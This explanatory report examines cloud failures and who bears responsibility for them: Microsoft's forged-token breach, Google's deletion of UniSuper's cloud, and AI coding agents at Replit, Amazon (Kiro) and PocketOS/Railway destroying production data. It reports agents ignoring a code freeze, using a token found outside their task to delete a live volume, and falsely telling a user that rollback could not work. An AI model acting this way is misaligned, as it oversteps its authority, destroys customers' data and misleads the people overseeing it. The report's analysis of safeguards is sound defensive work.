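The last two measures partly protect against both risks. The third depends on the service offering tokens with a narrow scope, which was at issue when an agent deleted a customer's database at the hosting company Railway. The fourth is the closest equivalent to MFA, because it requires a person who has something the agent does not. But the agent has to wait for that person, which would be impractical for a report that runs at three in the morning. A service could reasonably require a new sign-in only before commands that it can't undo, and let the agent do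 everything else with its token.

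## Failures in the provider's share: Microsoft's stolen signing key and UniSuper's deleted cloud

In 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials using forged login tokens that Microsoft's email service accepted as genuine. A year later, Google Cloud deleted computing systems belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, because Google staff had left a field blank. No customer setting caused either failure, but customers' existing logs and backups affected how much harm followed.

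### How a stolen key opened mailboxes

When somebody logs in to Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email for organisations, an identity system checks the password and any second factor, then issues a token. It signs the token with a signing key, a secret that only Microsoft should hold. The email service checks this signature instead of checking the password again and, if the signature is valid, opens the mailbox. Anyone with the signing key can therefore make a working token for any account the key covers. Multi-factor authentication doesn't stop the forger, who skips the login where the system would ask for it.

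The main public source on the intrusion is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US panel of government and private-sector experts. The intruders, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts such as Hotmail. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. But staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and they stopped that year after a major outage linked to the process. Microsoft had no system to alert them that an old key was still active.

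Even a working consumer key should not have given access to an organisation's mailbox. At customers' request, Microsoft had put its consumer and enterprise keys in one list, but it had not properly updated its token-checking software to tell them apart. The email service therefore accepted tokens for government accounts that were signed with a consumer key. The stolen key and this flaw gave the intruders access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox.

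The intruders used the stolen key selectively, to enter mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The intruders had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

### What the Board judged avoidable

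The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". If Microsoft had kept replacing its keys, finished automating their replacement or set an alert for old ones, the 2016 key would not have worked in 2023. Without the flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens, the intruders could not have used the key against the State Department or any other enterprise customer. Microsoft could also have stopped or detected the intrusion by looking for tokens that its systems had not produced.

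Other providers were already taking some of the precautions that Microsoft missed. Google records many of its tokens in a database when it issues them, so it can reject one that it never issued. AWS requires a separate signature for each request, and the signature authorises only that action. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that each protection it recommended was in use at one or more major providers. Other providers had strengthened their identity systems after a 2009 campaign against Google and other companies, which Google has linked to the group that breached Microsoft. It was reasonable for Microsoft to pause a process that had just contributed to an outage, but leaving it paused for two years without a replacement was much harder to justify.

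Nobody has publicly established how the key was stolen. In a September 2023 post, Microsoft said the intruders had most probably found it in a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory taken when it fails. Microsoft soon realised it had found no crash dump containing the key, and told the Board so in November, but did not correct the post until March 2024. The Board objected that for those months customers wrongly believed Microsoft had found and closed the gap.

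In its table of duties, Microsoft marks identity infrastructure as "shared" for finished applications such as Exchange Online. Customers manage their own users and login rules, but Microsoft alone was responsible for storing, replacing and checking the signing key.

Microsoft (2025) has since moved its signing keys into dedicated hardware and now replaces them automatically. By November 2025, it was also using standard software to check more than 94% of the tokens its enterprise identity system issued for use within the company. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), which covers the wider security programme, lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearing completion and another twelve as having made significant progress. Customers can't inspect the systems themselves, so they have to take most of this on trust.

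### Logs that cost extra

The State Department discovered the intrusion, not Microsoft. Its analysts had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual patterns in MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. The alert had produced false alarms before, but when it went off on 16 June 2023 the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen credentials or compromised a device, and took ten days to discover that they were forging tokens.

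The department had the log only because it paid for a premium government licence, which few, if any, of the other victims had. Microsoft turned on the extra logging for the Commerce Department after the intrusion, but this captured only new activity, so Commerce could not fully assess what the intruders had done. British investigators, who also lacked the logs, spent two days collecting victims' devices because they mistakenly thought the tokens had come from those devices.

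Private customers had the same problem. Insurance Journal (2023) carried a Reuters interview with Steven Adair, whose security firm investigated the compromise of a human rights worker's account. The client did not have the premium product, and Adair found nothing. "We basically became a spectator at that point," he said. Senator Ron Wyden, who had earlier pressed Amazon over the Capital One breach, compared Microsoft's pricing to selling a car and charging extra for seatbelts.

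For several years, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had been identifying important logs missing from Microsoft's basic enterprise licence. The agency believed that charging for necessary logs makes intrusions harder to investigate, as Goldstein wrote in *When Tech Vendors Make Important Logging Info Available for Free, Everyone Wins*. In July 2023, the month it disclosed the intrusion, Microsoft agreed to widen free access to logs. Its *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* promised standard customers detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log data. Microsoft also doubled the default period for keeping logs from 90 to 180 days.

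The change took longer than the announcement suggested. According to CISA, the expanded logs became available to all federal civilian agencies in February 2024. Other standard customers got MailItemsAccessed as a preview that May. *Increased security visibility through new Standard Logs in Microsoft Purview Audit* (arishojaswi, 2024), a post on Microsoft's community site, told administrators to run a command for every standard user so that the new records would upload. Customers who did not know about the command could have had an empty free log. Microsoft still charges extra to keep records for a year, and more for ten years.

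Logging has to be on by default to be of much use to customers who don't expect an attack, because nobody can create the records afterwards. Microsoft could fairly say that storing so much data costs money and that many customers would never look at it. The Board heard that few organisations analysed this log in detail, and thought smaller ones would find it difficult. The online shop would not have written its own version of Big Yellow Taxi, but after learning of a breach it could hire someone like Adair, who would need records from before the shop knew that anything was wrong.

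### The blank field at Google Cloud

UniSuper manages the retirement savings of more than 600,000 Australians. Its members lost access to their accounts on 3 May 2024, according to Capital Brief, which reported that logins were to return the following Thursday. The fund continued to trade and invest, but it expected members to see their balances as of 29 April at first, according to iTnews' *UniSuper private cloud, secondary systems taken out by "rare" Google Cloud "issues"* (2024).

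Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the outage to early 2023, when Google staff set up a private cloud for UniSuper. The private cloud was a group of virtual machines and their storage, managed with VMware software. The staff used an internal tool because UniSuper needed capacity in a particular place, and they left one of the tool's fields blank. The system defaulted to a one-year term, after which it would automatically delete the private cloud. Google says nobody knew about this default at the time.

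When the term ended, the system deleted UniSuper's private cloud without warning. Google notifies customers before deletions they request, but UniSuper had not requested this one. Whether a customer was warned therefore depended on who started the deletion, although the customer could lose just as much either way.

Google says its staff followed internal control procedures, which suggests that those procedures did not catch the blank field. The tool could have required a value or treated a blank as "no end date". As with public storage buckets, one mistake does far less harm than the other. Keeping an unwanted private cloud does less harm than deleting one in use, because it only costs some money and the customer will see the charge on the bill.

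Google lists three remedies: it retired the internal tool, checked every other private cloud of this type for the same problem, and corrected the behaviour that scheduled such deployments for deletion. But it also says it had replaced the tool in the last quarter of 2023, months before the deletion. That kept staff from repeating the mistake but left UniSuper's end date in place. Checking existing deployments when it replaced the tool would have prevented the deletion.

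Google also says that its services have strong safeguards, including advance notice, human review and soft delete, which hides data immediately but destroys it only after a waiting period. None of them prevented the loss of UniSuper's private cloud. A waiting period would have been especially useful, because UniSuper would have noticed the outage immediately and Google could have reversed the deletion.

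### Which copies survived

In a joint statement with Google on 8 May, UniSuper (2024) said it had duplicated its systems in "two geographies" but that the deletion had removed both copies. Google later described the private cloud as covering two zones, which are separate groups of data centres, within one region. On either account, the duplication protected UniSuper against a fire or power failure in one location, but not against the deletion of the whole private cloud, which contained both copies.

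UniSuper recovered from backups. The joint statement says these were held by "an additional service provider", while Google credits backups in its own storage service, in the same region, together with backup software from another company. Both may be accurate, since UniSuper could have kept copies in more than one place. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) gives a popular reading of the case, that the fund would have lost all its data on Google Cloud without a third-party backup. That reading needs qualifying if Google is right, because some of the backups used in the recovery were on Google Cloud too.

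UniSuper's backups survived because the deletion applied to its private cloud and not to the storage service. A failure affecting UniSuper's whole Google account could have made them inaccessible. A similar failure occurred in May 2026, when an automated action at Google wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a hosting company. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes an outage of about eight hours, even though Railway's databases ran in several zones. Google restored access to the account within minutes of Railway finding the cause, but the disks, machines and network each took longer to recover. InfoQ (2026) reported that Google had not publicly explained the suspension.

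A backup therefore protects against only some failures. If the shop copies its bucket to a second bucket in the same account, the copy survives a mistaken command to delete the first bucket but may be unavailable if the provider suspends the account. A copy with another provider protects against both, as long as no single person or program can delete both copies. An AI agent with a token for both buckets could delete the original and the backup in one task, much as the software company PocketOS lost recent backups along with its database.

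### What customers could do

UniSuper and Microsoft's customers could not have prevented these failures, and most of the usual precautions did nothing to limit them either:

| Customer's precaution | Forged tokens at Microsoft | Deletion at Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| MFA and strong passwords | No help; the intruders did not log in | No help; the deletion needed no login |
| A duplicate in another zone | No help; the intruders copied the mail | No help; the deletion covered both zones |
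| Detailed logs, with someone watching them | Revealed the intrusion | No help in preventing the loss |
| Independent backups | No help; nobody can take back copied mail | Allowed recovery |

Logs and backups helped because they did not depend on the part that failed. The State Department's alert was based on how programs were using mailboxes, so it could flag suspicious activity even though Microsoft's systems had accepted the tokens as valid. UniSuper's backups were outside the private cloud. Both measures were the customer's responsibility, and a customer who neglected them because the provider was reliable would have been at serious risk.

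This is a reason for customers to do their share, but it also increases what the provider owes them. A customer can keep backups with another company if its provider's are poor, but only Microsoft can provide a record of activity inside Exchange Online. Microsoft charged extra for that record, which customers needed to detect Microsoft's own failures.

### One failure, many customers

These two cases show that cloud failures are not always the customer's fault, but they are consistent with Gartner's figure of 99%, which leaves room for one provider failure in every hundred. Two examples can't show whether the providers' true share is higher or lower.

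A count of incidents can understate the effect of a provider's failures. Suppose a list contains 99 customer failures, each affecting one organisation, and the Storm-0558 intrusion, which affected 22. Customers would be at fault in 99% of the incidents, but the provider's failure would account for 22 of the 121 affected organisations, or 18%. The intruders could also have entered far more mailboxes than they did. A customer failure rarely puts so many accounts at risk, because one company's misconfiguration doesn't usually open other companies' accounts.

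The number of such failures is hard to know, especially for intrusions. UniSuper's members noticed immediately that they could not log in, so Google could hardly have hidden the deletion. The email intrusion came to light because one customer had bought the right log and written an alert for it. Without that alert, the intrusion might have continued for much longer, and a count of known breaches in the first half of 2023 would have missed it. Public lists are therefore probably more complete for outages than for quiet data thefts.

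Records of software flaws don't fill the gap. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that providers often did not publish a flaw in their own cloud when customers had nothing to install, and it recommended that they publish all of them. Microsoft reported 53 such flaws between January and November 2025, out of 1,096 vulnerabilities of all kinds. The disclosure is useful, but it counts flaws that Microsoft fixed, not breaches, and a provider that published none might be less open rather than more secure.

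An independent investigation can correct a provider's account. Microsoft left its crash-dump explanation in place until the Board questioned it. But the government disbanded the Board in January 2025, and senators asked for its return in a letter published that May (Office of Senator Warner, 2025). No comparable public investigation examined the UniSuper deletion, so customers have to rely on Google's statement that it was the first of its kind.

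## Replit and Amazon Kiro: one company supplying both agent and service

Replit lets users build and run software by describing what they want. In July 2025, its AI agent deleted a customer's live database. That December, according to press reports, Amazon's coding agent deleted part of a live AWS system. In both cases, the company that supplied the agent also ran the system it damaged, so it could have put a safeguard in either one.

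### The code freeze at Replit

The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. Lemkin spent nine days building an application with Replit's agent and had declared a code freeze, when nothing is supposed to change. Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the project's instruction file told the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. SaaStr also reports eleven warnings in capital letters.

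The agent ran a database command anyway, and Lemkin lost records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces Lemkin's posts and names the command, "npm run db:push". Such commands typically change a database's structure to match the definitions in a program's code, and they can remove tables in the process. When asked why, the agent said it had "panicked" because the database appeared empty. It generated that answer afterward, so the answer is poor evidence of the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, which serves an application's real users.

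The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed all earlier versions of the database and that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the data. Both statements were false, and the rollback worked when Lemkin tried it. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation already said a rollback would undo database changes. A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that Replit still had. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, with more knowledge of such tools, he "would have challenged" what the agent told him.

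Replit used some components from other companies. The model was apparently Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Neon hosted the database. But Replit decided how the agent and the database fitted together, and at the time it gave each application a single database for both testing and live use. An agent that needed to change test data could therefore change live data too.

SaaStr accepts some of the blame because it never imagined that the two were the same database. Lemkin could also have kept a separate copy of the records. But SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, so Lemkin could only ask the agent to comply. Snowflake's customers were in a similar position when they could remind their staff to use MFA but not require it.

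### What Replit changed

Masad replied on 20 July, calling the deletion "unacceptable" and announcing several changes. Some restrict what the service lets the agent do, while others try to improve the agent's behaviour:

| Change | Side | If the agent disregards an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases | Service | The live data is out of its reach |
| Better rollback and one-click restore | Service | The owner can undo the damage |
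| A planning-only mode | Agent | Depends on whether the mode removes the agent's editing tools or only tells it not to use them |
| Compulsory search of Replit's documentation | Agent | The agent may still give a wrong answer about recovery |

Separating the development and production databases would have prevented the loss of Lemkin's live records even if the agent had behaved the same way. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Replit launched the separation in beta that month. Currently, according to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can read a copy of the production database but can't change the original. If an owner removes a whole production database, Replit's support staff can recover it within seven days.

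Replit took much longer to remove the old arrangement than to announce the new one. Some applications that users had copied from others still ran on a shared development database, and Replit did not shut those databases down until 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion. Replit's *Fix a published app using a shared database* warned owners that they could permanently lose data if they didn't move in time. AWS avoided this risk by leaving old storage buckets unchanged, but their owners did not get the new protection.

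The agent can still affect live data indirectly, because it can change the structure of the development database, and Replit applies those changes to production when the owner publishes the application. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the owner test them on a copy, and waits for approval. But if a column has been renamed and the owner doesn't confirm this when Replit asks, the owner will lose the data in it. Many of Replit's customers may not understand that question. In *The 3 Pillars of Autonomy*, a talk on how Replit builds agents for people without technical training, Catasta (2025) said "I can't trust our users to make technical decisions". If that is right, an approval step protects these customers less than it would protect an engineer, and being able to restore the data matters more.

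Recovery has also become more complicated, because owners now have to know about two recovery tools instead of one. According to Replit's later instructions, a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default, and owners must restore production data separately. This separation makes sense because a shop that undoes a bad change to its website would not want to erase the day's orders.

The planning-only mode didn't last as long as the database separation. Replit released it as Plan mode on 5 September 2025 and promised in *Plan Mode* (Replit, 2025) that customers could use it without changing their code or data. By November 2026, planning no longer needed a separate mode. Replit now tells customers to ask for a plan in ordinary language and to say explicitly if they don't want the agent to carry it out. The agent could disregard that request, as it disregarded one in July 2025. This is less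 dangerous now because a mistake can't reach the live data directly, though it can still damage the code or the test database.

### What Kiro did at Amazon

The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* is the main source for the Amazon case. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025.

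Amazon published a reply on 20 February 2026, the day after the newspaper's report. It said the interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions. It also said the interruption did not affect storage, database or computing services, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. PC Gamer's *'The engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention'* quotes a statement in which Amazon placed the region in mainland China.

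Amazon called the interruption brief but did not give its length, so the figure of 13 hours comes only from the Financial Times's sources. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything. Amazon did not dispute that the tool was involved, but told the Financial Times that its involvement was a "coincidence".

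Amazon said the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave the engineer broader permissions than expected. It said the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting.

Employees gave the Financial Times a different account of the cause. They said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person. A second person would normally have approved such a change, but the engineers had not required that approval. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

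The plural refers to an earlier incident that, according to three employees, involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The two sides therefore seem to agree that a second incident occurred but disagree about which part of the company it hit.

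Afterwards, Amazon required peer review for access to production systems and gave staff more training. It described these as examples of "numerous safeguards" and mentioned no change to Kiro itself.

### Testing "user error" as an explanation

Amazon is right that Kiro's permissions set the limit on the damage it could do. Kiro could not have deleted the environment without a role that allowed it, whatever commands it tried to run. A narrower role would also have protected the system from a careless engineer or someone who had stolen the engineer's login. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers shouldn't generally be able to run commands in production, and that "AI or not" this much access called for peer review.

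AWS's security chief had given much the same explanation for the Capital One breach, saying that the bank's permissions were probably broader than intended. This time AWS was in the customer's position. Anyone sorting incidents by cause, as in the counts that attribute most cloud breaches to customers, would presumably classify this one as a misconfiguration and leave out the agent's role.

It is less clear who the "user" was. The word suggests the engineer who ran Kiro, but engineers at a large company don't usually set their own permissions. An administrator could have made the error, or the error could have been the decision to let agents inherit their operators' permissions. That decision would be Amazon policy, and correcting one engineer's role would not change it for the other engineers.

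The "user error" explanation also leaves out the habits that make broad permissions tolerable for people. An engineer may have permission to delete a production environment for years without coming close to using it. Faced with a fault, most would look for a smaller repair first, because they know that customers depend on the system and that they would have to explain the outage. They might also ask a colleague. The role records only that deletion is allowed, so an agent given the same role gets the permission without these habits and may treat deletion as one more way to complete the task. Docker, which sells products in this area, makes a similar argument about agents acting without a colleague to consult.

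Kiro's request for authorisation was meant to supply some of that caution. Amazon has not explained whether the engineer approved the deletion or had let Kiro proceed without asking. Either way, the decision lay with the person who had given Kiro the job, which is a weaker check than a colleague's approval. People also tire of checking. In a survey of 1,100 developers cited by TechTarget, 96% did not trust AI-generated code to be correct, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it. The survey's sponsor sells a code-checking tool, and reviewing code is a different task from approving a command, but the results suggest that people often skip checks they believe are necessary.

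Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures. Even if an agent were no more likely than an engineer to make a mistake in each action, it could cause more harm by acting more often. If, for illustration, one production change in 10,000 were disastrous, whoever made it, an engineer who made five changes a day for 250 days a year would cause a disaster about once in eight years. An agent that made 100 changes every day would cause between three and four a year. A role that was safe enough for the engineer would then be much too risky for the agent.

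On 11 March 2026, three weeks after its reply about Kiro, Amazon gave a broader explanation for outages on its shopping website. It said that only one incident had involved AI tools and that the cause was unrelated to AI, but accepted that its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have". According to *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026), an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool took from outdated internal documents. Fortune (2026) adds that an internal Amazon document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that somebody removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents.

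The March statement describes a person's mistake and a system that let it spread as two parts of one failure. That description also fits the December outage better than "user error" alone. Quinn, a consultant on AWS costs and a frequent critic of the company, goes further and accuses Amazon of crediting AI for successes and blaming people for failures. Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a commercial reason to defend it, but that doesn't make its point about permissions wrong.

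### Where the two companies put their safeguards

The main safeguard that Replit and Amazon each announced limits access to production systems. Replit stopped its agent from changing production databases, and Amazon required a second person's review before anyone could access production. Both companies control their agents' instructions, tools and prompts, so they could have relied on improving those instead.

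Replit's choice is the stronger evidence. Amazon maintained that its agent was not at fault, so announcing a repair to it would have been awkward. Replit admitted that its agent had done something unacceptable, yet still did not rely on better behaviour to protect live data. It has also kept the database restriction while loosening the planning mode. Two companies are a small sample, and both were responding to bad publicity, but their choices make sense because a database that refuses a harmful deletion is safe from any agent that attempts it, while better training only makes the attempt less likely.

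The agent can still do a lot of work under the restriction. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how a team at Kiro uses an agent to diagnose faults in its own live service. Only 3.1% of the agent's tool calls do anything other than read, so if the team required approval for all of those, people would have to review about 31 calls in every 1,000. But diagnosis is mostly reading, and an agent that builds or repairs software makes many more changes. This is why Replit gives its agent a separate database where it can make changes freely.

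Such restrictions are also easier to design for a company that supplies both the agent and the service. Replit knows which commands come from its agent and which database is live, so it can refuse the agent a change that it allows the owner to make by hand. Commands from the agent and the owner are harder to tell apart when another company built the agent, as in the deletion of PocketOS's database at the hosting company Railway. If the agent uses the owner's token, the service may receive only a valid command from an authorised account.

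## PocketOS and Railway: an agent deletes a customer's database

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms handle reservations, payments and customer records. A different company filled each of the four roles around the agent. PocketOS deployed the agent, Cursor had built it, Anthropic supplied its model (Claude Opus 4.6), and the hosting company Railway ran the service that stored the data. Each company could change only its own part, whereas Replit could change both its agent and its database after a similar loss.

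### One token and one command

The most detailed account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted on X the day after the deletion. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a version of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the virtual disk where a database keeps its files.

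The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line tool. The agent used it in a single API request containing a command called volumeDelete, and Railway's service deleted the volume, which held production data. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

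When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands the user had not requested. Crane calls this a confession, but The Daily WTF, a blog about software failures, objects that a language model can list the rules it broke simply because they are in the text it was given. Like the Replit agent's claim to have "panicked", the answer is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. But Crane says the rules matched Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. If so, the agent ran a destructive command despite being given written instructions not to do so unless asked.

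The next day, a Saturday, renters arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

### What Railway's service allowed

Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the web page for managing their systems, had 48 hours to undo it. Deletion through the API was immediate and final. Railway had documented this in *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, which warns that the command permanently deletes the volume and all its data. But a developer who knew only the dashboard would have had no reason to expect the API to work differently.

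Railway already had evidence that a customer could lose data because of this difference. On 13 April, eleven days earlier, a user wrote on Railway's support forum that they had run the same command on the wrong one of two volumes and lost a production database (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgres volume lost*). The post does not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard".

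The token's scope covered everything in the account. In Railway's statement on the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that "the right scope existed" but that the process of creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane's claim that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything, was an exaggeration, because Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or to one environment of one project.

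Even so, Crane had the stronger argument. Railway limited where its tokens worked but not which actions they allowed, so even the narrowest token permitted every action within its environment. A script that changes a live website's domains needs a production token, and The Daily WTF found after creating one at Railway that it could also delete the production volume. Akamai, another host, also makes volume deletion irreversible, but according to its *Delete a volume*, the command requires a permission specific to volumes, so a token that covered only domains could not use it.

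The third problem was the backups. Railway's documentation listed as a caveat that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and Crane concluded that Railway stored the backups inside the volume. Abdelwahab instead describes a "cascading delete", in which deleting the volume also made its backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Either way, the backups were unavailable to PocketOS that weekend. By contrast, Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a storage product that keeps backups independently of the volume, so a customer can still restore them after deleting the volume.

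### The three-month-old backup and the full recovery

Early reports said PocketOS had lost three months of data, while Railway later said it had recovered everything. Both accounts were accurate when published. Crane wrote in the post that the most recent recoverable backup was three months old and that PocketOS had restored its service from it. He added that after more than 30 hours Railway still could not say whether anything newer existed. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data.

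Railway lets customers schedule backups, and it also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails, whether or not the customer has set up anything. Customers cannot see or restore these disaster backups. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the company restored the data 30 minutes after he connected with Crane, according to the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). So PocketOS spent most of the weekend waiting for the right person rather than for the recovery. Neither company has said which copy Railway used or how recent it was.

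Customers cannot count on such a recovery. On 13 April antjanlaban had asked whether Railway's infrastructure might have a snapshot, and the employee replied that the deletion was permanent. The employee was also answering a duplicate thread, so the customer may have received more help there. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, which may have helped get the chief executive's attention, but Abdelwahab does not explain why the two requests ended differently.

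### How the parties divided the blame

Crane blamed Railway and Cursor. He accused Railway of accepting a destructive command without confirmation, issuing tokens with far too much power, and selling snapshots as backups even though they disappeared along with the original. He also objected that Railway was encouraging customers to connect AI agents to this system and had promoted its connection for agents the day before the deletion.

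Crane criticized Cursor, citing its advertised "Destructive Guardrails", which the company says can stop commands that would damage production systems. The Daily WTF reads Cursor's documentation as promising less. When an agent uses another company's tools, Cursor asks a person to approve each action unless the customer has exempted those tools. But the PocketOS agent sent its request with curl, an ordinary command-line program, rather than through Railway's tools for agents. Crane did not say in the post whether PocketOS had let the agent run such commands without approval. If so, PocketOS had switched off a check that might have worked. Otherwise, Cursor's check failed.

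Railway argued that its API had done what customers rely on it to do. The request carried a valid token, and the service "honored it" as it would a request from a script that tests and releases software. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had been "granted a fully permission API token" and had called a "legacy endpoint", an old part of the API without the delay. The words "granted" and "legacy" understate Railway's part. PocketOS had not given the agent the token for this task; by Railway's own account, the agent found it on a developer's machine. Railway's public API guide also listed the "legacy" command as the way to delete a volume.

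Many programmers blamed PocketOS. The Daily WTF faults the company for leaving a powerful token lying around, for not reading the documentation on backups, and for keeping its backups with the same provider as the database. The blog suggests that the three-month-old copy dates from when PocketOS still made backups elsewhere, and that stopping was a failure. On the forum Hacker News, several commenters complained that Crane had accepted no responsibility.

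The critics are right about the backups. A daily copy with another provider would have limited the loss to a day's bookings, and only PocketOS could have decided to keep one. Responsibility for the token is less clear. PocketOS should have protected it better, but Crane says the company would never have stored it if it had known what the token could do, and Railway concedes that its design made the widest scope the easiest to choose. Because the token was valid, a count of incidents by cause would probably attribute this one to the customer, as with Capital One's breach.

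Cursor and Anthropic said little or nothing in public. ABC News asked both for comment, and Live Science asked Anthropic, but neither outlet's report includes a reply. After the recovery, Tom's Hardware noted in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) that it had seen no statement from either company about their roles in the deletion.

### Whether an API should ask for confirmation

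Crane's first demand was that destructive commands require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. This set off a technical argument, because APIs are meant for programs, and nobody is present to type "DELETE" when a program runs. The Daily WTF says most cloud providers have no such step and expect customers to protect their tokens instead. A commenter on Hacker News replied to Crane that if every deletion needed a person, there would be little reason for an API to have delete commands.

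Others doubted that a confirmation would stop an agent. One commenter wrote that if the service had replied "Are you sure?", the agent would have answered yes, and if deletion had taken two requests, it would have looked up the second. Railway's command-line tool, for example, asks for confirmation before deleting a volume, but a script or an agent can skip the question by adding "--yes" to the command.

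The commenters described several designs that ask for more than a yes:

- A dry run returns a list of what the command would delete, along with a code that the caller must send back to go ahead. The code is valid for that one deletion only.
- Deletion protection is a setting on the database itself. The caller has to turn it off with a separate command first, and the customer can withhold permission for that command.
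- Soft delete, as in Railway's dashboard, leaves time to undo the command.

A dry run might have helped PocketOS. If the agent really had mistaken the volume for a staging one, a reply naming the production database would have shown it the error. But the agent could also have ignored the warning and sent back the confirmation code. Deletion protection is stronger because turning it off requires a permission, as with the block on public access that AWS places on new storage buckets. It would not have stopped an agent holding PocketOS's account-wide token, because the agent could have used the token to turn the protection off.

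Soft delete does not depend on the agent's judgement or the token's scope. It suits automation better than confirmation, because a script that deletes old test volumes every night can run without waiting for a person. The provider has to store the data longer, and a customer with a legal duty to erase personal data has to wait until it is permanently deleted. Both drawbacks are small when the period is two days.

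### What Railway changed

Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API within days. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced the change, saying that one request "shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database". AWS took far longer to introduce its block on public buckets, but Railway had an easier job because its dashboard already had the delay and customers' scripts could presumably keep sending the same command. Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups, promised to reconsider how customers create tokens, and directed customers to a separate connection for agents.

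| Safeguard | Who could have supplied it | On 24 April 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delay before deletion becomes final | Railway | In the dashboard, but not the API | 48 hours in both |
| Backups that outlast the volume | Railway, or PocketOS with another provider | Railway had copies that only its staff could restore; PocketOS's own was three months old | Railway keeps backups through the delay |
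| A token limited to one environment | Railway to offer, PocketOS to choose | Available, but PocketOS's token covered the whole account | Railway promised to make the choice clearer |
| A token limited to one kind of action, such as changing domains | Railway | Not available for ordinary API tokens | Still not available for them |
| Keeping the token where the agent could not read it | PocketOS, or Cursor by restricting which files the agent could open | Missing | A connection that needs no token in the editor's settings |
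| A person's approval before a destructive command | Cursor to offer, PocketOS to leave on | Advertised by Cursor, but nobody approved the deletion | No change reported |

The delay would have spared PocketOS most of the damage. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so 48 hours would have been ample. But 48 hours may be too short for other companies. If a volume is deleted on a Friday afternoon and nobody at the company works or reads Railway's email with the restoration link over the weekend, the data will be gone by Monday morning. Restoring a volume can also be difficult. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, another post on Railway's forum, an anonymous user describes accidentally deleting a development database and failing to recover the data from the soft-deleted volume.

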